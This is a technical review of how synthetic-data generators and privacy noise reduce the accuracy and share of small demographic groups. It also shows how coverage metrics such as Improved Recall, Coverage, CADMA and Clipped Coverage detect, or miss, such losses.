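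The generator has a disparate impact if the losses of any two groups differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose a classifier trained on real records is right for 90 per cent of the majority and 80 per cent of the minority, while one trained on synthetic records is right for 88 and 72 per cent. The majority loses 2 points and the minority loses 8, so the disparity is 6 points. The original 10-point gap doesn't count because the generator did not cause it.

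Most earlier work on fairness in synthetic data tries to remove the real data's biases by deliberately learning a different distribution. Under this definition, a perfect copy of the real distribution has no disparate impact, however unequal the real data is.

Andrey and colleagues divide a generator's errors into two main kinds. Approximation error occurs when the model cannot express a group's distribution, however many records it learns from. Estimation error occurs because the model learns from a limited number of records, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. The random error in an estimated share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so a group with a tenth as many records has about 3.2 times the error.

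Approximation error can also fall mostly on a small group. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority, and the majority is ten times as large. A model that cannot link the disease to the group gives everyone the average rate, 11.8 per cent. This is 1.8 points too high for the majority and 18.2 points too low for the minority, and more data would not correct either error.

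### Small size and complexity

To separate these causes, Andrey and colleagues used generators based on probabilistic graphical models. These generators choose a graph of direct links between columns, count how often values in linked columns occur together, and sample new rows that fit those counts.

The graph limits which dependencies between columns the model can represent. MST, the simplest of these generators, uses a tree, in which each column depends directly on at most one other. GreedyBayes lets each column depend on several others, up to a fixed limit, and PrivBayes is similar but adds privacy protection. AIM repeatedly selects informative sets of columns to measure, each with up to three columns in this study.

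The researchers generated artificial tables of 40,000 records with six yes/no columns, one of which recorded group membership. They compared four settings, each with ten random versions.

- In the base setting, the two groups were equal in size and similar in complexity.
- In the second, one group made up only 10 per cent of the records.
- In the third, the groups were equal in size, but that group's distribution was more complex, with one column depending on three others.
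- In the fourth, the group was both smaller and more complex.

Without strong privacy noise, every method reproduced the smaller group less accurately in the second and fourth settings. In the third setting, MST nearly always did worse on the more complex group, although it had rarely done better on one group than the other in the base setting. GreedyBayes showed a similar pattern when each column could depend on only two others.

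The two disadvantages also reinforced each other. A version of AIM without privacy noise treated both groups about equally in the third setting, so complexity alone did not create a disparity. But its disparity was larger in the fourth setting than in the second. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM selected a graph that suited the majority and was too simple for the minority, which would mean that a model can reproduce a group's distribution poorly even when it is able to represent it.

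### The census experiment

The same study used about 490,000 real records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The records came from California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania and covered only white and Black people, with roughly ten white people for every Black person. The researchers trained each generator on 80 per cent of the records and used it to produce 500,000 synthetic ones. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

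They measured accuracy with two-way marginals, which are tables of how often each combination of values occurs in two columns. For each group, they averaged the total variation distance between the real and synthetic versions of every table, then multiplied the average by 100. In the results below, ε is the privacy setting, and a lower value means more noise.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
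|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 10 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| AIM, no noise | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| GreedyBayes, up to four links, no noise | 3.25 | 3.42 | 10.06 | 10.03 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 5.30 | 5.15 | 14.05 | 13.28 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 7.57 | 6.96 | 16.05 | 16.34 |

Every generator had at least twice as much error for Black people as for white people of the same gender. The disparity was just as clear without privacy noise, so noise cannot be its main cause. AIM did better at ε = 10 than without noise, perhaps because the noise-free version, which the researchers adapted themselves, took a different number of measurements.

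Errors also grew with the number of columns considered together. For Black men, AIM's error at ε = 10 was 3.86 for single columns and 28.26 for combinations of four. A data provider who compared only single columns would therefore miss most of the error.

Andrey and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict income level and tested them on data from real people. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen person with a high income above a randomly chosen person without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The next table shows how much AUROC fell, multiplied by 100, when classifiers were trained on synthetic instead of real data.

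| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 10 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 7.89 | 10.37 | 8.05 | 9.97 |

With AIM and PrivBayes, Black people again lost more AUROC, but the differences were much smaller than in the first table. With MST, however, white women lost more than Black men, even though MST had reproduced white women's records more accurately than any other group's. A classifier depends only on the relationships that help it predict income, so errors elsewhere in the table may not affect it. Record accuracy and AUROC loss therefore can't substitute for each other.

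All these generators were graphical models. Andrey and colleagues expect the distinction between approximation and estimation error to carry over to deep generative models, but they did not test this. Testing it in deep models would be harder because there is usually no clear way to tell which distributions a deep network can learn. The smaller groups also had roughly 22,000 people each, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups of a few hundred.

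### Why noise affects small groups more

The privacy noise in these generators provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one person. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. (Many generators use a looser version with a small extra allowance, δ.)

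Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy budget, is enough to protect a single count. A generator that measures many tables has to divide this budget among them. If it divides a budget of 1 evenly among ten tables, the noise in each count averages 10 in either direction.

Hiding one person's presence takes as much noise in a small group's count as in a large group's, because one person changes both counts by the same amount. An error of 10 is 1 per cent of a count of 1,000 but 50 per cent of a count of 20. This can create or amplify systemic bias, according to slides introducing NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

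Privacy methods may also limit extreme values before they add noise. For example, a standard method for estimating an average privately first moves any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. This changes only the data of people with unusual values, and Abdel-Azim and colleagues note that it introduces a bias that does not disappear as the dataset grows.

### Privacy methods that enlarge or shrink minorities

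Ganev and colleagues found that privacy noise can either increase or decrease small groups' share of the synthetic data, depending on the method. They compared three private generators on data that included census records and Texas hospital discharges. As privacy became stricter, PrivBayes generally made group sizes more equal, which they call a "Robin Hood" effect, while PATE-GAN usually made them less equal, a "Matthew" effect. DP-WGAN had mixed results.

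They attribute the PrivBayes result to negative counts. Noise can push a small count below zero, and PrivBayes replaces negative counts with zero. Suppose 200 minority records are spread evenly over 100 combinations of attributes, and 9,800 majority records over another 100, so that each minority combination has 2 records and each majority combination has 98. If the noise has an average size of 10, replacing negative counts with zero raises the average minority count from 2 to about 6.1 and leaves the majority counts almost unchanged, so the minority's share of the records rises from 2 to about 6 per cent.

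Noise produces most of the records in this larger minority group. These extra records fall almost evenly across the combinations, regardless of the real pattern, so they weaken the group's characteristic structure.

PATE-GAN trains several discriminators, called teachers, on separate parts of the real data. The generator learns from another discriminator, which learns from the teachers' noisy votes. In the census data, PATE-GAN produced hardly any members of the smaller gender group when that group made up less than 10 per cent of the records. In the hospital data, the threshold was 25 per cent. The only exception was the strictest privacy setting.

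Noise was only one cause of these losses. When Ganev and colleagues reduced the digit 8 to a tenth of its usual frequency in a set of handwritten digits, PATE-GAN produced no 8s, even without noise. They suggest that the teachers failed to classify the rare digit as real.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on minority groups, or varied more in their accuracy on them, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk those groups. In a milder version of the digit test, performance also dropped sharply for some digits that look like 8, such as 2, 5 and 9. A group that isn't rare can therefore lose accuracy because it resembles one that is.

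In its review of earlier comparisons, *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) reports that methods based on noisy tables of counts, including MST, tend to preserve accuracy for subgroups better than private GANs do.

### Results for deep generators

Newer studies cover three common deep generators for tables: CTGAN (a GAN), TVAE (a variational autoencoder) and TabDiff (a diffusion model). In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested all three, and private versions of CTGAN and TVAE that they built, on six financial datasets. The table shows the percentage of records with the rarer outcome in three of the datasets. The outcomes are events such as defaulting on a debt, so the results do not directly concern demographic groups.

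| Source of records | Income over $50,000 | Credit card default | Financial distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 23.9 | 22.1 | 6.68 |
| TabDiff | 22.8 | 20.3 | 6.32 |
| CTGAN | 25.3 | 32.1 | 33.0 |
| TVAE | 22.7 | 14.6 | 1.86 |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 10 | 18.7 | 14.9 | 8.96 |
| Private TVAE, ε = 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

TabDiff's shares were slightly below the real ones each time. CTGAN's were too high, probably because it oversamples rare categories during training.

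The private TVAE lost the rarer outcome almost completely, but the noise was only partly responsible. On the income data, the outcome's share fell from 22.7 to 11.8 per cent when Zuo and colleagues replaced the parts of TVAE that leaked information, before they added any noise. With noise added at ε = 10, the share fell to zero. At ε = 1, where stricter privacy requires more noise, it was 3.09 per cent, so more noise does not always mean a greater loss.

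Even a correct share can be misleading. On the income data, a Gaussian copula, an older statistical model, produced 24.1 per cent high earners, very close to the real 23.9. But a classifier trained on its output had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of only 0.516, compared with 0.818 for real data and 0.5 for guessing. The copula had preserved almost nothing that distinguished high earners from other people. *CTTVAE* (2026) found that TabDiff, a diffusion model, had some of the best overall accuracy among deep generators but did not bring the improvement in classifying rare outcomes that the paper's own method did.

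Rare categories can also disappear altogether. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual form of mode collapse in tables and presents a repair for categories that CTGAN and TVAE leave out.

The evidence is less consistent for demographic groups. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three GANs on intensive-care records and compared the real and synthetic shares of subgroups defined by age, race, gender and survival. CTGAN produced 21 subgroups at less than 80 per cent of their real share and 32 at more than 125 per cent. It under-represented white patients who survived, especially older women, and greatly over-represented Black men who died. The other two GANs reproduced both groups more accurately.

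Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Asian patients made up 2.4 per cent of about 38,600 patients, so their subgroups averaged fewer than 60 patients each. In a synthetic table of the same size, random sampling alone would typically change the size of a subgroup of 60 by about 13 per cent.

Generators can distort large groups too. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) tested four deep generators on a simulated population of 50,000 adults. All four matched the overall distributions, but their errors in categorical variables, such as the proportion of people with diabetes, grew when the researchers divided the population into five levels of social disadvantage. The diffusion model and one other also produced too little variation in measurements such as blood pressure.

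Few of these studies show how privacy noise in a diffusion model affects each group. On census income data, *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) reports that a diffusion generator's average error in two-way marginals rose from 0.103 to 0.218 with privacy protection. A private version of CTGAN had an error of 0.313. These averages cover the whole population, so the error for a minority could have risen much more.

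### Training a separate model for each group

If a shared model favours the majority, one option is to train a separate model for each group. Andrey and colleagues tested this with their graphical models. Their method uses 1 per cent of the privacy budget to estimate group sizes and the rest to train the models. Each person's record affects only one model, so every model can use the full remaining 99 per cent.

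The table compares errors in two-way marginals for the census data, on the same scale as before.

| Generator | Black men, shared model | Black men, separate model | Black women, shared model | Black women, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, no noise | 12.03 | 2.98 | 11.21 | 3.16 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 8.22 | 4.44 | 8.10 | 4.59 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 8.60 | 8.12 | 8.80 | 8.51 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 16.05 | 7.80 | 16.34 | 7.13 |
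| MST, ε = 1 | 16.32 | 16.42 | 16.59 | 15.43 |

Without privacy noise, separate models reduced AIM's errors for Black people by about three-quarters. They learned from the same records as the shared model, so most of the original error must have come from the shared model's failure to capture patterns in the data, rather than from a shortage of records.

Strong privacy removed most of this benefit for AIM and MST. Suppose the generator needs a table with 400 cells and the noise in each count averages 10. The 392,000 training records would average 980 per cell, so the noise would be about 1 per cent of the average count. A separate model for Black women would have about 45 records per cell, so the noise would be about 22 per cent. If the relationship in the table is the same for everyone, the separate model loses accuracy without gaining anything.

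Andrey and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that separate models do worse than shared ones at ε = 1. PrivBayes still benefited from separate models, with its error for Black men falling from 16.12 to 10.78, and AIM's errors for pairs of columns fell slightly. But AIM's errors for combinations of three columns rose from 16.72 to 17.86 for Black men and from 16.53 to 17.99 for Black women. The loss of AUROC also increased for both groups with all three private generators.

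Weaker privacy did not guarantee better predictions. At ε = 10, using separate models with MST halved the marginal error for Black men but nearly doubled their AUROC loss, from 8.05 to 15.91. With AIM, using separate models reduced AUROC loss for all four groups.

Bi and colleagues describe partial pooling, which combines each group's data with an estimate for the whole population. The less information a group has, the more its estimate moves towards the population estimate. This would reduce the noise in a small group's records, but it could also make the group look more like the majority than it is.

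## How coverage of the real data is calculated

Studies of synthetic tables compare counts, which works for only a few columns at a time. Photographs, medical scans and wide tables have too many possible combinations of values to count, so researchers convert each example into a list of numbers, usually with a pretrained neural network, and measure distances between real and generated examples in the resulting feature space. The choice of network affects the results but not the formulas.

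### Why one score is not enough

The most widely used score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, researchers fit one multidimensional bell curve to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then measure the distance between the two curves:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ is the mean of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and r and g stand for real and generated. Lower values are better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

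Suppose the real data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two generators both match the mean. The first has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it produces only typical cases and lacks coverage. The second has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it produces too many implausible extremes and lacks fidelity. Both generators have an FID of 0.25.

FID can also miss the loss of a rare group. In the earlier example population, 95 per cent of cases lie around 0 and 5 per cent around 8, which gives a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 2. A model whose output followed a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have a perfect FID of zero. Yet only about 0.3 per cent of its output would lie above 6, compared with 4.9 per cent of the real data.

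*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) scored fidelity and coverage separately for brain scans generated by a diffusion model. The generated scans were hard to tell from real ones by eye, but only 38 per cent of the real scans had a generated scan close by. When the researchers compared two sets of real scans from different patients, the figure was 97 per cent.

### Precision and recall

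Precision measures fidelity, and recall measures coverage. If P is the real distribution, Q is the generator's, and the support of a distribution is everything it can produce, then

precision = probability that a case drawn from Q lies in the support of P

recall = probability that a case drawn from P lies in the support of Q

These definitions depend only on whether something can occur, not how often. In the earlier hospital example, type B patients fell to a twentieth of their real share, but recall would still be 100 per cent because the generator could produce them. Recall in this strict sense detects mode dropping but not mode compression.

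The first version of these metrics, from 2018, produced a curve. For data that falls into categories, recall at each point on the curve is

recall(λ) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)/λ)

As λ approaches 0, this becomes the strict recall defined above. At λ = 1, it equals one minus the total variation distance, so it also falls when groups have shrunk. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that several popular single-number metrics, including the two described next, correspond to the strict end of such a curve.

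### Improved Recall and Coverage

Nobody knows the true supports, so researchers estimate them from samples. Let x₁ to x_N be real points and y₁ to y_M generated ones, and let r_k be the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Improved Recall, which Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, is the share of real points that lie inside a ball around at least one generated point:

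Improved Recall = (1/N) × number of xᵢ for which ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ r_k(yⱼ) for some j

Coverage, from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, puts the balls around the real points instead:

Coverage = (1/N) × number of xᵢ for which ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ r_k(xᵢ) for some j

The usual settings are k = 3 and 50,000 samples for Improved Recall, and k = 5 and 10,000 samples for Coverage.

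Improved Recall is still used. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) cites it as evidence that a new image generator covers the modes of ImageNet. In the paper's comparison, the GAN BigGAN-deep has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, while the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has 0.83 and 0.57. FID alone would not show that the two models produce about equally realistic images but DiT-XL/2 has twice the recall.

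However, a generated image that resembles no other has distant neighbours and therefore a large ball, which may contain real images that the generator cannot reproduce. When Naeem and colleagues added such outliers to generated images, Improved Recall rose by more than 11 per cent for faces and 15 per cent for bedrooms, while Coverage rose by less than 2 per cent. In another test, they used data with ten clusters and reduced the share of output in nine of them at the same time. Improved Recall did not reflect the loss until 90 per cent of the output was in the tenth cluster, whereas Coverage fell gradually.

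Nishankar and colleagues found that Improved Recall can even move in the wrong direction. When they discarded 80 per cent of the generated brain scans, it rose from 8.6 to 30.8 per cent, because the remaining scans were further apart and the balls around them were therefore larger. Coverage fell from 38.4 to 15.2 per cent. They describe the experiment as a test of mode dropping, but they discarded scans at random, which thins every mode equally and leaves the underlying distribution unchanged. The fall in Coverage therefore shows that it depends on the number of generated samples.

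A third metric, β-recall, uses a neural network that maps the data into a roughly spherical cloud. For each fraction β, it finds the smallest sphere that contains that fraction of the generated points. It then calculates the share of real points that have at least one of those generated points in their neighbourhood. The final score is highest when this share equals β at every value of β. Since there is only one sphere for each β, a rare group far from its centre may count as peripheral, even if the group has a clear core of its own.

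### How few generated points can cover a group

With equal numbers of real and generated points, even a perfect generator does not reach 100 per cent Coverage. A real point is uncovered if its k nearest neighbours in the combined sample are all real. For large samples, the probability of this is 1/2^k, so the expected score at k = 5 is 96.9 per cent. Naeem and colleagues prove that this expected score does not depend on the type of data or the number of dimensions.

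The same reasoning shows how Coverage responds to mode compression. If a generator produces a fraction ρ of a group's proper share, spread evenly over the group, the expected Coverage within the group is

1 − 1/(1 + ρ)^k

| Output as a fraction of the group's real share | Coverage, k = 5 | Coverage, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 59.8% | 97.4% |
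| 0.05 | 21.6% | 62.3% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Coverage therefore falls when a group is compressed, but less than proportionally, and larger neighbourhoods can hide the compression almost completely. Coverage for the whole population falls even less. At k = 5, it would drop only from 96.9 to 93.7 per cent if a generator cut a 10 per cent minority to 2 per cent.

The formula assumes that generated points are spread evenly. When they concentrate near the centre of the data, a few of them may fall inside the balls around many real points. In *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, Park and Kim (2023) increased the relative diversity of generated data from 0.2 to 1, and Coverage stayed at 1.

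### Matching each real case to a different generated one

Suppose, as an extreme example, that the real data contain 90 majority and 10 minority records, and the generated data contain 98 and 2. All records within a group are identical, so each real record's neighbourhood contains its whole group and only that group. Every real record therefore has a generated record in its neighbourhood, and Coverage is 100 per cent, although the minority has lost four-fifths of its share.

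*CADMA* avoids this by letting each generated point count only once. The method has three steps.

1. It lists every pair in which a generated point lies inside a real point's ball.
2. An algorithm selects as many of these pairs as possible without using any real or generated point twice. This is called a maximum matching.
3. The number of selected pairs, divided by the number of real points, gives the capacity-aware coverage.

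In the example, all 90 real majority records have a partner, but only 2 of the 10 minority records do. Capacity-aware coverage is therefore 92 per cent overall and 20 per cent for the minority.

*CADMA* also defines two diagnostic scores. "Mode dropping" is the share of real points that have a generated point nearby but no partner of their own, which equals Coverage minus capacity-aware coverage. "Mode collapse" is the number of generated points that lie inside at least one real ball but have no partner, divided by the number of real points. The table shows both scores for three possible outputs.

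| Generated majority and minority | Coverage | Capacity-aware coverage | "Mode dropping" | "Mode collapse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 98 and 2 | 100% | 92% | 8% | 8% |
| 100 and 0 | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The last row shows why "mode dropping" is a misleading name for under-supply. When the minority disappears completely, its members no longer have a generated point nearby, so the under-supply score falls from 8 per cent to zero. A developer who relied on this score alone could mistake the loss of a group for an improvement.

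In this example, capacity-aware coverage equals one minus the total variation distance, and neither measure shows which group is underrepresented. Breaking coverage down by group requires labels and an extra calculation. This breakdown may also be ambiguous, because there can be several maximum matchings. All of them contain the same number of pairs, but if two groups' neighbourhoods overlap, different matchings may leave different people unmatched.

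The matching can still help a developer see what is missing. For a GAN trained on ten classes of small images, the real images with no generated image nearby included old-fashioned aircraft and roosters. The GAN also generated too few ostrich-like birds and too many red cars.

Results for guidance are harder to interpret. When the guidance scale of DiT-XL/2 rose from 1.5 to 4, the "mode collapse" score increased from 4.2 to 14.5 per cent, but capacity-aware coverage also increased, from 78.6 to 82.6 per cent. *CADMA* attributes the increase in coverage to better image quality, which made more generated images similar enough to real ones to match. The test used 25 real and 25 generated images from each of 1,000 classes, so it could not detect a change in the classes' shares.

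### What the limit on radius does to unusual cases

A real point in a sparse region has a large ball, so a poor generated example may count as being near it. *CADMA* therefore limits every radius to the average:

radius of xᵢ = min(r_k(xᵢ), average r_k over all real points)

In a simulation with one real and one generated outlier, this limit made the overall score less sensitive to the outliers. But it makes real outliers harder to cover. Suppose a patient's k-th neighbour is twice the average distance away, with k = 70, the default in *CADMA*. The limit halves the radius, which in ten dimensions reduces the ball's volume to 1/1,024. If the density is roughly even inside the original ball, a perfect generator would place about 70 points there but only about 0.07 in the smaller one. The patient would usually count as uncovered even though the generator is perfect.

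The limit can also keep a small group's score from being inflated. A group of 50 real records is too small to fill a neighbourhood of 70, so without a limit the balls around its records would extend into other groups, and majority output could be matched to minority records. The limit prevents this if the groups are far enough apart. A developer could score a second sample of real data in the same way to find out how much of a group's shortfall comes from the limit.

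### Clipped Coverage

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, count the generated points in each ball but do not match them. If nᵢ is the number of generated points in the ball around xᵢ, the uncorrected score is

(1/N) Σ min(nᵢ/k, 1)

A real point receives full credit only if its ball contains at least k generated points, and extra generated points around one real point do not make up for missing ones around another. Even with a perfect generator, some balls will contain fewer than k generated points by chance. With k = 5 and large samples, a perfect generator's uncorrected score would average about 0.75.

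Salvy and colleagues therefore calculate the expected score when a known proportion of the output is useless, and use the result to correct the scale. A final Clipped Coverage of 0.8 means that the output covers the data as well as a sample of 80 per cent good examples and 20 per cent noise. If a 90/10 population became 98/2 in the output, with both groups spread smoothly and k = 5, the score would be about 0.93. That is close to the result from matching, but "7 per cent noise" would poorly describe output in which every record is realistic and the whole loss falls on the minority.

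Unlike *CADMA*, Clipped Coverage does not limit the radius of its balls. Each ball extends to the k-th nearest real neighbour, so the same standard applies to dense and sparse regions. This is fairer to real outliers, although the neighbourhoods of a very small group may still include members of other groups.

*CADMA* compared these metrics in four simulations, two with artificial clusters and two with small photographs. In two of the four, the researchers moved output from most clusters or classes into a single one, and in the other two they replaced good output with outliers. The table shows the average distance between each metric and the score the researchers considered correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recall Cover is a stricter version of Coverage that requires several generated points in a ball. P-recall, which Park and Kim proposed, estimates the probability that each real point lies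 within the generated data's support.

| Metric | Average error |
|---|---|
| CADMA's capacity-aware coverage | 0.027 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.035 |
| Recall Cover | 0.093 |
| P-recall | 0.174 |
| Coverage | 0.209 |
| Improved Recall | 0.213 |
| β-recall | 0.355 |

The gap between the first two is small, and Clipped Coverage did slightly better in one of the four simulations. In the simulations that moved output between groups, the score treated as correct was one minus the total variation distance, the quantity that matching estimates, so a good result for *CADMA* is unsurprising. The groups were all the same size, so the results do not show how accurately any metric measures the loss of a rare group.

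Salvy and colleagues tested a rare group by adding pictures of trucks to the real images but not to the generated ones. Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew. But a missing group can lower the score by only about its share of the data, so losing a 1 per cent group entirely would lower it by about 0.01. That drop could be hard to distinguish from chance, because in a separate test with 50,000 ImageNet images, the score's standard deviation across repeated samples was as high as 0.008.

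### Diversity without reference data

The Vendi Score measures the variety of a sample without comparing it to real data. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table of the similarity between every pair of examples, from 0 to 1, and divide it by the number of examples. If the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are λ₁ to λₙ, then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of distinct examples. It is 1 if all n examples are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

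This score is useful when no reference data exists, but it cannot show which groups are missing. For example, if a dataset contains two groups that have nothing in common, each made up of identical records, and their shares are 90 and 10 per cent, the score is 1.38. It stays the same if the shares are reversed or if an invented group replaces the minority.

The score can also change little when a small group loses variety. When groups have nothing in common, the total score depends on the geometric mean of their individual scores, weighted by size. If the effective number of distinct cases in a 10 per cent minority halved, the total would fall by only 7 per cent, and an 8 per cent rise in the majority's effective number would offset that.

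*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports both diversity and coverage for ImageNet generators. RQ-Transformer's images were more varied than those of the diffusion model LDM (Vendi Score 2,214 against 2,155), but far fewer of the real images had a generated image nearby (Coverage 0.59 against 0.93).

### Sanity checks that every metric failed

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of metrics on simulated data where they could work out how a good metric should behave. The coverage metrics were Improved Recall, Coverage, β-recall, Recall Cover, P-recall and symmetric recall, which is the lower of Improved Recall and Coverage.

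Most checks tested both the general pattern, such as whether a score fell as clusters disappeared, and specific values, which usually had to be within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in extreme cases. The researchers averaged ten runs, and a metric had to pass every version of a check, often in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Each of the six coverage metrics had between 9 and 13 passes among its 30 results. Coverage and Recall Cover did best.

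Several of the failures matter for rare groups.

- **A difference in one dimension.** Real and generated data differed by six standard deviations in one dimension and matched in up to 1,000 others. Every metric failed. With 1,000 matching dimensions, the difference adds less than 1 per cent to the typical distance between a real and a generated point. A synthetic table could therefore give everyone in a small group the wrong value in one important column with little effect on the score.
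- **Shrinking clusters.** Improved Recall, β-recall and symmetric recall failed to respond properly when nine of ten clusters shrank together.
- **Merged clusters.** None of the six showed the right pattern when one wide cluster replaced two separate ones, as can happen when a variational autoencoder blends two groups.
- **Sample size.** No metric gave stable results from 1,000 points upwards when the real and generated samples grew together. Comparing the score of a group of 300 with that of a group of 30,000 would therefore partly measure the difference in size.

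Even passing a check may mean little. In the check with shrinking clusters, the main requirements were that the metric had to fall by at least 0.1 by the time nine of the ten clusters had lost about 95 per cent of their weight, and by at least 0.2 by the end. At the 95 per cent point, the overlap between the real and generated distributions has already fallen by about 0.86. All ten clusters also started at the same size, so the suite did not test whether a metric would detect the loss of a 1 per cent group.

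Some failures, however, reflect disagreement about what coverage means. In one check, a generator adds invented clusters to the real ones while the sample size stays fixed, and a metric passes only if coverage remains high. Salvy and colleagues object that the real clusters then receive fewer samples, so a metric that measures this supply should fall. Räisä and colleagues accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, but argue that one that fails on simple data is unlikely to be reliable on complex data. They advise against using any of these metrics to judge whether a generator is good in absolute terms. P-recall is the only coverage metric they recommend for detecting lost modes.

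The study predates Clipped Coverage and *CADMA*, and it did not include the Vendi Score or the information-theoretic metrics that Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2024) proposed in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*. Salvy and colleagues ran Clipped Coverage through the same code, and 14 of its 30 results were passes, one more than for Coverage. Two results failed narrowly, with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 where the suite required 0.95. But Clipped Coverage also failed the checks on sample size and on a difference in one dimension. *CADMA* also relies on distances between neighbours, so matching alone is unlikely to make it sensitive to an error in one column among hundreds.

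## How the choice of feature space and groups changes the coverage result

The result of a coverage metric depends on the features an auditor chooses. For images, these usually come from a pretrained network. For tables, they are the columns, rescaled and with categories converted to numbers. If two kinds of case have the same distribution of features, a generator can replace one kind with the other without changing that distribution, so no metric computed on those features can detect the loss.

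### A missing group in a table

Suppose a table has two columns for 10,000 patients: income, spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 dollars, and a yes/no entry for a disease. The disease affects 500 patients and is unrelated to income. A generator produces 10,000 records, none with the disease.

In the original units, having the disease counts for as much as one dollar of income. A sick patient's fifth-nearest real neighbour is about 25 dollars away, and so are many healthy generated patients. If each column is divided by its standard deviation, the disease counts for 4.6 units, but a sick patient's fifth-nearest sick neighbour is less than 0.02 units away, so no healthy record falls within a sick patient's neighbourhood.

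Unrelated columns can hide the group again, as in the earlier sanity check where the difference was in one dimension. The table shows Coverage of sick patients, using five neighbours. A perfect generator would score 97 per cent.

| Columns used | Coverage of the missing group |
|---|---|
| Income in dollars, disease as 0 or 1 | 97% |
| Both columns rescaled | 0% |
| Rescaled, plus 100 unrelated columns | about 74% |
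| Rescaled, plus 300 unrelated columns | about 94% |

The last two figures assume that the unrelated columns follow independent normal distributions. Counting the patients with the disease would reveal the problem in every row.

Rescaling can also change the coverage result. Dividing a yes/no column by its standard deviation puts the two values 2 units apart if half the patients have the attribute, and about 10 units apart if 1 per cent do. This makes rare attributes more visible, but a few wrongly coded records can then have a large effect on the distances.

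### What image networks register

Inception, the network used to compute the Fréchet Inception Distance, was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 was trained on images alone. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compares image generators using CLIP and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. It describes CLIP's features as closer to concepts and DINOv3's as closer to visual structure. The two best generators swapped ranks depending on which network was used to measure realism.

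*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell et al., 2024) compared three networks, Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, with human judgement. People in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia saw a reference image and chose which of two others showed a more similar object. CLIP and DINOv2 matched their choices significantly more often than Inception did in all three regions. But when the two candidates were at nearly the same distance from the reference, agreement was close to chance for all three networks, so all three may miss small differences within a group.

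Whether one set of images is more diverse than another also depends on which differences count. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets of eight images was more diverse. In a pilot with known answers, people were right 26.7 per cent of the time when the question named no attribute. Naming one, such as the colour of the apples, raised this to 53.3 per cent, and asking people to count the attribute's different values before answering raised it to 77.9 per cent.

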